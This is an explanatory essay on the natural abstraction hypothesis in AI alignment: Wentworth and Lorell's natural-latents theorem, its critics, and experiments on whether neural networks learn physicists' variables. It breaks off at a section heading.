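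*Quantum Coarse-Graining* (2016) argues that observers may even disagree about which set of possible states to use for a system, whereas all reference frames in relativity describe the same events.

An agent with finer control can do everything a clumsier one can and more, whereas no inertial frame in relativity is better than another. One might therefore look for an entropy that doesn't depend on agents. *Spontaneous irreversibility and objective thermalization in stochastic modifications of quantum theory* (2025) objects that an agent who put all of phase space into a single cell would say that every system was in equilibrium. It looks for an objective approach to equilibrium in stochastic modifications of quantum theory.

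Wallace shows that for an agent with complete control, the entropy is the Gibbs entropy. Treating the finest possible description as the true one would require no new physics, but it would therefore lose the entropy increase that Clausius's formula gives for an expanding gas.

Sometimes, also, neither of two descriptions is finer than the other. Suppose one person counts the heads in each half of the tray, and another counts the heads among the odd-numbered coins and among the even-numbered coins. Both can calculate the total number of heads, but neither can work out the other's counts without looking at the coins again.

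## When must two learners' concepts translate into each other?

Two people who count the same coins in different ways may each be unable to work out the other's count from their own. AI safety researchers worry that people and neural networks, the systems behind most of today's AI, may have a similar problem. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until the network predicts well, but nobody chooses the variables it ends up using. Those variables may or may not correspond to human concepts such as "tree" or "temperature".

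The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the claim that the world has low-dimensional summaries that many different kinds of learner will converge on. Such a summary, or abstraction, keeps a few variables of a system, such as the temperature of a gas, and discards the remaining detail. The hypothesis comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

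In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth compares neural networks to the bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists can simulate its chemistry, but they understand it by supposing that it gathers information about its surroundings and looks for sugar. Wentworth wants a mathematical way to get from the low-level numbers to that kind of description, for both bacteria and networks.

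If a machine's concepts match ours, we can look for those concepts inside it and refer to them when we specify its goals. Otherwise, we may have no reliable way to tell it what to protect. A reader of the online essay *Natural Latents: The Concepts* comments that "good" and "seems good but is actually bad" might both be natural abstractions, so even with matching concepts, someone would still have to make sure the machine was aiming at the right one.

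Wentworth supports the hypothesis by pointing out that children learn a word like "dog" from a handful of examples. There are about 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte images, and no child could see enough labelled pictures to rule out every wrong way of sorting them into dogs and non-dogs. Children must therefore already group things much as adults do before anyone teaches them the word. This is good evidence about people, but it is weaker evidence about machines because people have similar brains and senses.

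### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner can guarantee that its concepts will translate into another's. They model a concept as a latent variable, or latent, which a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Two learners, Alice and Bob, observe a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂. They assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in the two parts, but their latents may be completely different.

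A latent Λ *mediates* between the parts if they are independent once we know its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

It is *redundant* if either part is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. It accounts for all the dependence between the parts, and anyone can recover it from just one of them.

The model case is a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, whose temperature we don't yet know. Let X₁ and X₂ be the microstates of two small chunks of the gas, some distance apart. If each chunk is a cubic millimetre of argon at room temperature and pressure, it contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ atoms, whose velocities determine the temperature to within about 2 millionths of a kelvin, so we can find the temperature from either chunk alone. Once we know it, the positions and velocities in one chunk give practically no help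 in predicting those in the other. So temperature is very nearly a natural latent.

A single atom is too small to serve as a part, because its velocity gives very little information about the temperature. The choice of parts can also change which quantity is natural. Suppose a freely moving, insulating piston separates two bodies of gas. At equilibrium they have the same pressure but may have different temperatures, so pressure, but not temperature, can be a natural latent between them.

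The learners' initial knowledge also matters. If both already know the temperature exactly, the chunks are independent for them, so the only natural latent is a constant, which carries no information.

### Why a translation must exist

The central theorem says that a redundant latent R is a function of any latent M that mediates. The exact version has a short proof:

1. Because R is redundant, R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
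2. Fix a value m of the mediator. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. These two quantities are always equal. For any value r, the probability that both equal r is therefore the same as the probability that one does. By independence it is also the square of that probability, so P(R = r | m) = P(R = r | m)².
4. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Each value of M thus leaves just one possible value for R, which makes R a function of M.

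If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so it must be a function of whatever mediating latent Bob uses. If Bob's latent is also natural, each is a function of the other, so the two carry the same information.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. He could also use all of X₂, for the same reason. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each be enough to determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

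Real systems rarely satisfy the conditions exactly. In practice M may leave some information shared between the parts, and each part may leave some uncertainty about R. Measuring all of these in bits, the theorem becomes

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

The left side is the uncertainty about R that remains once we know M. The first term on the right is the information the parts still share given M, and each of the other two is the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing one part. If all three terms are small, Bob's latent nearly determines Alice's. The proven bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so for 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other.

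### Two thousand flips of a coin

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. We flip it in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because the flips are independent once we know the bias. We can estimate the bias from either batch alone to within about 0.016, the typical gap between a nearly fair coin's bias and its fraction of heads in 1,000 flips.

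If Alice thinks in terms of the coin's bias and Bob remembers only how many heads came up in the first batch, they can understand each other quite well. Bob's number also mediates between the two batches, because once that number is known, nothing else about the first batch helps to predict the second. If Bob remembers 700 heads in 1,000 flips, Alice's bias must be close to 0.7.

No finite number of flips determines a coin's bias exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell test their bound on a cruder variable, which is in effect whether at least half of the first batch came up heads. Someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this variable on average, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. With this error counted twice, the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the variable. The first batch fully determines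 the variable, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the limit drops to 0.058 bits.

A small error in bits doesn't rule out mistakes in unusual cases. On a yes-or-no question, 0.12 bits of uncertainty could still mean a wrong answer 6% of the time. This matters if the concept is part of a machine's goal and the rare cases are the dangerous ones.

The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the table shows how different variables deal with it.

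| Variable | What the second batch alone reveals about it | Information the batches still share once we know it |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Its value to within about 0.016 | 0 bits |
| Whether at least half of the first batch are heads | Nearly everything | 2.9 bits |
| The full list of flips in the first batch | Very little | 0 bits |
| Whether the total number of heads is odd or even | Practically nothing | 4.9 bits |

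The variable in the last row, the parity of all 2,000 flips, fails both conditions. Reversing any one flip changes it, so a person who has seen 1,000 flips still needs all the others to determine it. Even if the coin lands heads only 1% of the time, the number of heads in 1,000 unseen flips is odd with a probability within a billionth of one half. Parity also adds to the dependence between the batches instead of explaining it, because anyone who knows the overall parity and one batch can work out the parity of the other. A learner could track it, but there is no reason to expect other learners to do the same.

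Parity is an extreme case, but almost all functions are hard to predict from only part of their input. Wentworth considers a function that takes a million bits and outputs one bit, with the output for each input chosen by a coin toss. For almost all such functions, someone who knows all but 50 of the input bits can predict the output hardly better than chance. Quantities that a learner can estimate from part of a system are therefore rare, which gives some reason to hope that different learners will settle on the same ones.

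### Gases are easier than dogs

Many systems have no natural latent. Suppose somebody flips the coin only three times and each flip is a separate part. A flip has only two outcomes, so any variable it determines is either constant or matches the flip, and the other two flips don't reveal how that flip landed. The bias still mediates between the flips, but one flip isn't enough to recover it.

Ordinary concepts raise a similar difficulty because, as a reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* points out, no single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. The reply grants that this is an open problem and considers a weaker condition, that most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog. This condition doesn't work as it stands, because tricks similar to parity can spread a message over many variables so that any 2% of them reveal it but no single one reveals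 anything.

Another option is to use large groups of dogs as the parts, so that the latent is what dogs in general are like. This looks circular, because we need the concept of a dog to assemble the groups. Wentworth replies that clustering programs work despite the same circularity. They assign each item to a cluster according to the cluster's average properties, recalculate the averages from the items, and repeat. One equation defines membership in terms of the averages, another defines the averages in terms of membership, and together they usually have only a few solutions.

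Another reader objects that somebody has to decide which properties to compare, and that we know fur and barking matter only because we already know about dogs. Wentworth accepts that this is a separate problem. He expects the clusters to come out much the same whichever properties we use, so that comparing genomes or barks would group dogs together either way. That is plausible for animals, whose properties tend to go together, but it isn't part of the theorem.

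### Is energy a summary for any mind?

Wentworth often starts from the world instead of the learner. His early essay *What is Abstraction?* describes natural abstractions as "a property of the territory", meaning the world as opposed to anyone's map of it, and draws examples from statistical mechanics. One reader of his later work called thermodynamics' approach "territory first" because it starts with how heat behaves rather than with a concept people already have.

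Molecular collisions in a gas magnify even the smallest error in our knowledge of its microstate. After a while, an observer with slightly imprecise measurements can predict little about an isolated gas beyond what follows from conserved quantities such as its energy. Wentworth therefore thinks that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have to use the energy and a canonical distribution, as a physicist does. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, finds this part of the argument appealing. A mind a little cleverer than ours would not discover a "double-energy" that gave better predictions. Only simulating the whole gas from nearly perfect data would improve on the physicist's forecast.

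This argument is strong for predicting a gas that nobody disturbs, but weaker for agents who can intervene, since Hahn's second pulse used detail that seemed to have disappeared. A summary of the gas may also need to include more than its energy. The amounts of Jaynes's two kinds of argon are conserved too, and a mind with whifnium pistons would have to track them. Two minds could therefore both need the energy of the gas and still summarize the gas differently.

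Wentworth has said that abstractions are properties of the universe in the same way as the conservation of energy and the second law. These comparisons support different conclusions, because energy is conserved regardless of anyone's macrovariables, but whether entropy has increased can depend on them. Even so, no agent can run an engine indefinitely on the heat of a single bath.

A causal state is only sometimes a natural latent, although some readers have suggested that natural latents generalise causal states. Causal states are the coarsest classes of past histories that predict the future as well as the whole past does. If the past is one part of a system and the future is the other, the causal state mediates between them, and the past determines it. To be a natural latent, it must also be recoverable from the future. The energy of an isolated gas meets this condition, as do other quantities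 that stay the same while everything else becomes random. But after three flips of a coin of unknown bias, the causal state is the number of heads so far, which can't be recovered from three more flips.

*Three Kinds of Ontological Foundations* separates the argument about the gas from the translation theorem. It also describes a third approach, which would show that many kinds of training lead minds to use equivalent internal representations. Ideally, all three would pick out the same concepts, but the essay doesn't claim to show that they do.

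### What the learners must already share

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine drew attention to the possibility that two theories might make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell get around this by assuming that Alice and Bob already have a good deal in common:

- They have the same predictive distribution over the same observables.
- They divide those observables into the same parts.
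- Each uses a latent that accounts for all the dependence between the parts.

Having seen the same data isn't enough to meet the first condition. If Alice knows the temperature of a gas and Bob doesn't, they assign different probabilities to what they will find in the two chunks, and the theorem doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply if only one of them can tell which kind of argon each atom is, unless they leave that difference out of the observables. Whether learners with different sensors can meet these conditions is a separate question.

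Even when all the conditions hold, they guarantee only that someone could calculate Alice's latent from Bob's. Bob need not have the same concept. His latent could be a complete list of the positions and velocities of the particles in one chunk of gas. We could calculate the temperature from that list, but Bob might never have done so, and no single part of his model would have to correspond to temperature.

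Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect that a learner will often represent the natural latent itself. It is the smallest mediating variable, so it suits a system with limited capacity to transmit information. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it suits a system that shouldn't rely too heavily on any single input. It is reasonable to expect this of learners under such pressures, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

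*Elementary Condensation* introduces a related theory by Sam Eisenstat, whose 2025 paper argues, roughly, that agents who divide up data well enough will agree about the concepts in it. *Condensation and Relevance* explains that this theory, like that of natural latents, starts by assuming agreement on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. Other researchers want to relax this assumption. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) looks for convergence between world models learned from slightly different datasets.

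### The criticisms of 2023

Two years before the translation theorem, Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan published a long review of Wentworth's research, and Soares published a shorter, more exasperated one. All four paid particular attention to an earlier result, the telephone theorem. According to this theorem, information passed through a chain of stages, like a whispered message in the children's game, either survives perfectly or disappears in the limit of an infinitely long chain.

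Soares objected that the theorem doesn't help with a concept like "window", because there are only finitely many windows. He thought Wentworth had good intuitions but oversold his mathematics. Lang, Jenner and Chan similarly objected that a theorem about infinite distance leaves out the abstractions people use, such as the speed of a rotating gear, which matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed that he needed finite results and admitted he had underestimated how hard they would be to get. The 2025 theorem largely resolves this objection, since it applies to as few as two parts and has explicit error bounds.

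Another objection, about how learners encode what they know, remains unanswered. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stores Alice's concept scrambled by such a function, the two versions contain exactly the same information and the theorem holds, but nobody could translate Bob's version back into Alice's in practice. People who want to read a machine's concepts need a translation they can calculate. Wentworth fully accepted this objection and said he was working on it.

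Lang, Jenner and Chan also worried that three years of work had produced no major experiments, even though Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right theory quickly rather than to persuade others.

They disagreed most about how to divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If the parts are the two positions, either one reveals which side both particles are on. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and the distance need not reveal the side. So whether the parts share redundant information can depend on how the pair is divided.

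Wentworth answered that physical influences act locally, so the natural parts are small patches of space and time, and it makes no sense to use variables that mix distant patches. Jenner was not convinced, because the centre of mass seems a reasonable variable even for many particles spread over a wide area. Wentworth's answer also relies partly on how learners get their information, since he argued that an agent's senses will not normally mix distant patches before the agent begins to learn.

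## Do a learner's senses and goals decide which abstractions it finds?

Wentworth's reply to Jenner relied partly on how an agent's senses receive information, which suggests a learner with different senses might find different abstractions in the same world. Martín Soto argues for this in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024), a conversation with Wentworth, and adds that a learner's goals may matter too. They discuss the pressure of a gas, one of Wentworth's best examples.

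### One atom in a gas

We can group the microstates of a gas into macrostates by pressure. Someone who cared only about one particular atom's position would group them by that position instead. Soto points out that knowing the pressure wouldn't help this person, because the atom could be anywhere in the container at any pressure. Pressure would then be a good summary only for people who care about large-scale behaviour.

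Wentworth answers that this person has nothing better to use. In argon at room temperature and pressure, an atom travels about 200 times its own width between collisions, so each collision magnifies a small error in its path by a factor of a few hundred. Suppose someone knew the position of every atom to within 10⁻²⁰ of an atom's width, a precision that quantum mechanics rules out. They would still lose track of the atoms after eight or nine collisions, in less than two nanoseconds. From then on, Wentworth argues, the pressure, volume and temperature contain practically all the information from the earlier measurements that helps predict where the atom will be, though that is very little. For some quantities, such as a late digit of the atom's position, no forecast is better than a guess. Wentworth accepts that someone who cared only about those would need no abstractions.

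This answer is weaker if the observer can mark the atom. Collisions scramble the atom's direction within nanoseconds, but it drifts away from its starting point slowly. In a box of still argon ten centimetres across, knowing which half the atom started in improves a forecast of its position for about a minute. For that long, the atom's rough location is a useful variable that pressure, volume and temperature leave out. To use it, an observer needs a way to tell this atom from the others, just as Jaynes's chemists need whifnium to tell A1 from A2.

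Wentworth grants that abstractions depend on observation. In this account, people's observations determine what they can distinguish, and people can only decide how much of that to discard, not which macrostates to track. Wentworth also agrees with Soto's restatement that each observer can make a limited set of distinctions and a natural abstraction is a summary of that set, so an observer with different senses may end up with a different summary.

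That claim brings Wentworth close to Shalizi and Moore, who hold that the observer supplies the measurements and the dynamics determine the causal states. It is also weaker than the claim in *What is Abstraction?* that natural abstractions are a property of the territory.

### Is it circular to call pressure useful?

Nine days after the conversation, Soto (2024) gave a more general argument in *Why does generalization work?* A list of microstates gives us no reason to group them by pressure unless we already care about some other grouping. We could justify tracking pressure by its relation to temperature, or by its effect on whether a person can survive in a room, but temperature and survival are macrovariables too.

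Soto suggests that people find pressure natural because they are large-scale patterns themselves. For the same reason, a change in pressure can kill them and is easy for them to detect. The exact position of an electron is hard to detect and almost never makes the difference between life and death. People notice and care about regularities of their own kind, so they would see a regular world whatever the world was like. A universe that looked random to us might be full of creatures tracking patterns that we can't recognise.

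Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, distinguish the idea that a concept is natural because of how the world is from the idea that it is natural because of how the mind is. If Soto is right, the second kind of naturalness is easy to mistake for the first.

One reader of *Why does generalization work?* replied that some groupings require more precise measurements and more memory than others, whoever uses them. Suppose we divide the visible spectrum into 400 bands, each one nanometre wide, and define "red" as the 200 bands with the longest wavelengths. An instrument whose readings are off by up to five bands will misclassify fewer than 1% of the bands. If "red" is instead 200 bands scattered at random, the same instrument will be wrong about 45% of the time. Defining this scattered category takes about 395 bits, compared with about 9 for a single boundary. Precise measurements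 and extra memory use physical resources, so any learner has a reason to avoid the scattered category.

Soto could say that the scattered bands might be neighbours for some other creature. The reader had anticipated this and asked why anyone should expect such a creature to exist. The order of the wavelengths isn't a human convention, because a prism bends neighbouring wavelengths by similar amounts. But the argument from effort leaves many easy categories to choose from, since a boundary at 550 nanometres is no harder to use than one at 600.

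Another reader asked for an explicit example of a universe in which two sets of creatures live in the same microstates but can't detect each other. The reader wanted to exclude the trivial case, where the universe is really two unconnected systems with one set of creatures in each. Soto described what the example would need but didn't construct one. Soto doubted that the trivial case could be excluded, because creatures with truly independent patterns are in effect in unconnected systems, and also accepted that the argument is fundamentally trivial.

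The circularity is real, but it shows only that usefulness has to be for something, not that every grouping serves some creature equally well. A third reader noted that the creatures have to persist over time, which already limits the available groupings. As the four-state system showed, such a limit can exclude most groupings and still leave several.

### Two goals on one board

Goals can affect which abstractions learners find, even when the learners have the same senses. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) describes a game on a six-by-six board of squares, each black or white. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor around it and can change the colour of the square under the cursor. Agent A scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. Agent B scores a point for each black square in the central four-by-four block and each white square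 around the edge.

With unlimited memory, either agent could store a separate instruction for every square and use no abstractions. If training favours short programs, A will probably learn to distinguish the top from the bottom, and B the centre from the edge. Knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is central, because the central block contains 8 of the 18 squares in each half.

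One reader replied that if both agents played on the same board, each would need the other's abstraction to predict the other's moves. They want opposite colours for 18 of the squares, so each would have a strong reason to learn it. This is a good reply for agents that share a world and interfere with each other, but agents that played separately would not have this reason to learn the same abstractions.

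*Abstractions are not Natural* concludes that learners will converge on the same abstractions only if they have similar senses, environments, goals, and limits on memory and computation. If so, the natural abstraction hypothesis may amount only to the claim that similar learners learn similar things. Honeybees, for example, use a dance to tell other bees where to find nectar. People can understand the dance, but only because researchers who wanted to understand bees spent years studying it. So a learner that is able to learn a concept won't necessarily arrive at it without trying.

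In a comment, Wentworth rejects most of these conditions. The learners do need mostly the same environment, but they don't need similar goals or limits. If capable learners with different goals failed to converge, this would count against the hypothesis. They don't need similar senses either, although the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts once people had instruments to detect them. Wentworth expects each environment to contain a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weaker agents use some of them, and a fully general agent can use nearly all. Any correct reasoning that takes little computation would have to use them. An agent could avoid them by simulating the world in full detail, but this might take exponentially more computation.

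Grad accepted that the right choice of entropy depends on a person's interests as well as on the precision available. Wentworth claims that interests matter less as a learner becomes more general.

### Does general intelligence remove the dependence on goals?

Soto asked Wentworth why this dependence didn't threaten a plan of his for making AI safe. The plan is to find the part of an AI system that searches for ways to reach a goal, and redirect it towards a goal people have chosen, described in the AI's own concepts. But by the time anyone looks inside the system, it may have developed a goal about some obscure arrangement of molecules. Its concepts may have changed to suit that goal, and people might not recognise them.

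Wentworth replied that some goals require general intelligence. For example, if the players of a board game don't learn how to win until late in the game, they do best early on by gathering resources and information that will be useful whatever the winning condition turns out to be. An agent in this position has a reason to learn many abstractions and to be able to pick up new ones quickly. Wentworth thinks people have this ability and that any AI powerful enough to be dangerous will have it too.

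Soto extended the reply with the example of infrared light. People used what they could see to work out that infrared light exists and to build thermal cameras, which now let them track differences in heat almost as if they saw them directly. Two learners that keep extending their abilities in this way may end up with similar concepts even if they start with different senses. Soto found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for it. He also suspected that dependence on the observer would not be a serious obstacle in practice.

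Uncertainty about goals can push learners toward the same abstractions, but how far depends on what information the world preserves. Suppose an agent looks at the 36 squares, the board disappears, and somebody then announces the target pattern and asks how many squares match it. If the target can only be A's or B's, the agent needs to remember just two numbers, the score for each. If it can be any of the 2³⁶ possible patterns, the agent has to remember every square. Uncertainty about the goal makes the agent remember more, but it doesn't lead it to a small set of variables that serves every goal.

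When a gas is left undisturbed, only a few quantities, such as its total energy, soon remain useful, and they are the same for agents with very different goals. Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest for systems that lose most traces of their past. It is weaker for systems that keep a lot of detail, such as a printed page or a strand of DNA, because agents with different goals can need different parts of that detail.

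A commenter on the conversation raised a further difficulty. Agents with many different final goals, the things they want for their own sake, may all want energy, tools and information, and so need the same concepts to get them. But they could define the final goals themselves using any concepts. The commenter's example was kosher animals, a category that few people outside Judaism would arrive at unprompted. An AI might understand heat and money exactly as people do and still have a goal that has no short description in human terms.

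This matters for redirecting an AI's search, because people may need to identify its existing goal to replace it safely. Wentworth had said that people could understand even a strange molecular goal once they paid attention to it. The commenter replied that learning a concept for one's own purposes is easier than working out which concept another agent is using for an unknown purpose. The second task may also require first understanding many other unfamiliar concepts that build on one another. Wentworth's argument about general intelligence makes it likely that a capable AI will have most human concepts available, but it doesn't show that the AI's goal will be built from them.

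### Objections from physics

In the essay *An Ontology of Representations*, Margot Stakenborg responds to Wentworth's work up to 2025 and argues that even thermodynamics doesn't support the natural abstraction hypothesis. Stakenborg accepts the mathematics of natural latents and agrees that today's neural networks come to resemble one another, but disputes whether this shows that any sufficiently capable mind would find the same concepts. Some of the essay's objections are much stronger than others.

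Coarse-graining isn't unique. In classical mechanics the size of the cells in phase space is arbitrary, and Stakenborg infers that different divisions will produce different macrostates and therefore different abstractions. But choosing the cell size is separate from choosing the macrostates. For a fixed number of molecules, changing the cell size only shifts every entropy by the same amount, so two learners could use different cell sizes and still have identical concepts of temperature and volume.

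The choice of macrovariables matters much more, as Jaynes's argon example shows. If the objection is about this choice, it is sound, but it applies to entropy and not to energy, which is Wentworth and Lorell's main example of a natural latent in a gas.

Stakenborg also objects that physicists can't explain why entropy rises towards the future without the Past Hypothesis, an assumption about the beginning of the universe. On this view, the natural abstractions of a gas aren't really properties of the gas. But although the Past Hypothesis helps explain how the gas came to be out of equilibrium and why it then changes in one direction, we don't need it to explain why energy is a good summary. Even if the universe had begun in a state of high entropy, a sealed flask of gas in equilibrium would still keep its energy and lose the other details of its earlier microstate.

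Another objection is that temperature has no single physical basis. In an ideal gas, it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but radiation, which has no molecules, also has a temperature. Stakenborg therefore regards temperature as a useful large-scale summary rather than a division that already exists in nature.

This can equally be evidence for the other side. Suppose a sealed furnace contains argon and thermal radiation at 1,500 kelvin. The argon atoms have a typical speed of about 970 metres per second, and the radiation is most intense at a wavelength of about 1.9 micrometres. Someone who measures only the atoms and someone who measures only the radiation will both get 1,500 kelvin. A natural latent has to be recoverable from each part of a system, but the definition doesn't require the same calculation for every part. Temperature is a better candidate for a shared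 concept because two observers with different instruments can both find it.

The essay then describes physics as a patchwork of theories that apply at different scales and don't always join smoothly. For example, treating light as rays predicts infinite brightness along the bright curves that form where a curved surface focuses light. Treating it as waves predicts a finite brightness and adds fine fringes. A learner that knew only about rays wouldn't reach the fringes by making small corrections to the ray theory. This is a good reason to doubt that concepts learned at one scale will carry over to another. But it doesn't show that two learners studying the same light at the same scale would disagree, and Stakenborg allows that learners may converge across a wide range of scales that matter to people.

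The hardest objection to answer is that networks might agree because their training data have a common source. Cameras record the narrow band of wavelengths that human eyes can see, microphones record the range that human ears can hear, and people decide what to photograph and write about. Satellite images, medical scans and protein structures add variety, but they also come from instruments that people designed for their own purposes. If the common source explains the agreement, we could infer little from it about a mind with other sources. One reader replied that shared data couldn't be the whole explanation, citing a training method that had found useful structure in both text and gene activity.

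This objection challenges the evidence but doesn't establish that learners with other instruments would disagree, and the furnace example shows that they sometimes won't. Stakenborg draws a modest conclusion for AI safety. Systems trained on human data may well keep using concepts that people can recognise, which is useful. But that would be because of how companies currently train AI, which could change, and not because the world guarantees it.

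### Finer descriptions and crossing ones

Jaynes's examples of experimenters who assign different entropies to the same object include two kinds of disagreement. In some, one experimenter's description *refines* the other's, which means we can calculate the second description from the first. In others, the descriptions *cross*, which means we can't calculate either from the other. Jaynes wrote about experimenters rather than learning machines, so applying his examples to AI is an inference from his work.

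Suppose two machines learn about argon from records of experiments. The first machine's records include experiments with whifnium, and it learns to track the amounts of two kinds of argon, A1 and A2, in each half of a container. The second machine's records don't include those experiments, and it tracks only the total amount of argon in each half. If the left half holds half a mole of A1, or a quarter of a mole of each kind, the second machine stores half a mole in both cases. We can add the first machine's two amounts to get the second machine's total, but we can't recover the two amounts from the total alone.

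Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't cover this pair. The second machine may still discover that it is missing a variable if somebody uses whifnium pistons in its presence, though it might need new instruments to measure that variable.

By contrast, Jaynes's two descriptions of a Rochelle salt crystal share only temperature. One adds pressure, and the other adds strain and polarisation. Crystals at the same temperature and pressure can differ in strain, and crystals with the same temperature, strain and polarisation can be under different pressures. Two machines, each trained on one set of experiments, would share the concept of temperature, but neither could calculate the rest of what the other tracked.

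| Two learners | What both can work out | Relation between their descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One with a colour camera, one with a black-and-white camera | Brightness | The colour description refines the other |
| Argon with and without whifnium data | Total argon in each half | The description with whifnium refines the other |
| Two sets of experiments on Rochelle salt | Temperature | They cross |
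| Agents A and B on the 36 squares | Nothing about where a square is | They cross |

If an AI is like the first argon machine and people are like the second, someone who could read the AI's variables could still recover the human concept by calculating the total amount of argon, and could use that total to state a goal. Without whifnium, they couldn't tell how much A1 was in a bottle, but they could understand what the AI was tracking, because it would be a subdivision of a category they already had.

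With Rochelle salt, someone searching the second machine's variables for the pressure wouldn't find it, however skilled they were. They would also have to learn about strain and polarisation with no category of their own to build on. The crossing case therefore bears more on whether people could understand an AI's concepts and whether they could state their own goals in its terms.

Differences in senses alone may not produce many crossing descriptions. An AI with all the data people have, plus more from other instruments, could in principle refine every human description. But every learner discards some information, and its goals influence what it discards. Agents A and B see the same board, and their descriptions cross because each stores only what its own score requires. If an AI discards a distinction that people care about, they can't recover it from the AI's summary. They would have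 to go back to the data it learned from or measure the world again.

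## Do trained networks find the same abstractions?

Researchers can read every number inside a trained network, so they can check whether its description of a system matches a physicist's, refines it or cuts across it. They can also compare networks with each other. Two networks may agree because of structure in the world, shared training data, a shared design or the method of comparison. An experiment can separate these explanations only if it changes one factor and keeps the others fixed.

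### Counting variables from video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, asked how many variables a network needs to describe a moving system when it has only video to learn from. They collected videos of nine systems, including a pendulum, a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), a lava lamp and a flame. Each colour frame has 128 × 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers. But the motion of a simple pendulum depends on just two variables, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. The method has three stages:

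1. A network compresses two successive frames into a shorter list of numbers and uses the list to predict the next two frames.
2. An algorithm estimates how many independent variables the lists contain. If there are two, the number of lists within a small distance r of any given list grows as r². If there are four, it grows as r⁴.
3. A second network compresses the lists into exactly that many variables.

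The estimates were right for the systems whose number of variables was already known, for example four for a rigid double pendulum and six for an elastic one. Chen and colleagues used some knowledge of physics to get these numbers, rounding each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs.

The variables did not directly match the physicist's. To recover the usual ones, Chen and colleagues had to train another network on examples with known answers. For the simple pendulum, that network was off by about 6 degrees in the angle and 43 degrees per second in its rate of change. They point out that many sets of variables can describe the same motion. For instance, we could replace two variables with their sum and difference without losing any information. Shalizi and Moore allow the same freedom when they say that the dynamics determine the macrostates but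 not their labels.

The number of variables is therefore good evidence of structure in the system, at least in the part that a camera can record, but the choice of variables is not, because it depends on the network and its training. Later methods narrow that choice by adding requirements. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) looks for variables that change smoothly over time. *Atom as an Agent* (2026) derives a macrovariable from microscopic configurations. It notes that the macrovariable's form depends on the type of model the researcher chooses, and that the data determine only the numbers within that form.

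### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million adjustable numbers, which makes it tiny by current standards, and it learned to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.)

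Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. They applied the network to five new samples of solar systems and, for each sample, used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. The program found five different formulas, and three of them didn't contain the distance. It did find Newton's law when the answers came from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

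Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on a much simpler system, a counter that moves along a row of five squares. At each step the counter goes left, goes right or stays put, and it can't pass either end. The networks learned to predict the next move from the earlier ones. The researchers then gave them new tasks that depended on the counter's position. The networks tended to give similar answers for positions with the same legal moves, in effect grouping the three middle squares together.

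This grouping isn't Markovian, because the counter can reach the left end in one step from the second square but not from the third. A transformer can still predict legal moves with it, because at every step it receives all the earlier moves and can work out the legal ones from scratch. Other networks read one move at a time and have to carry a summary forward, which is probably one reason they did better. One of these, an LSTM, scored 0.78 for treating histories that end on the same square alike and 0.92 for telling different squares apart, on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. Both learned from the same kind of data, so the difference comes from their design.

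### Kepler's variables or Newton's

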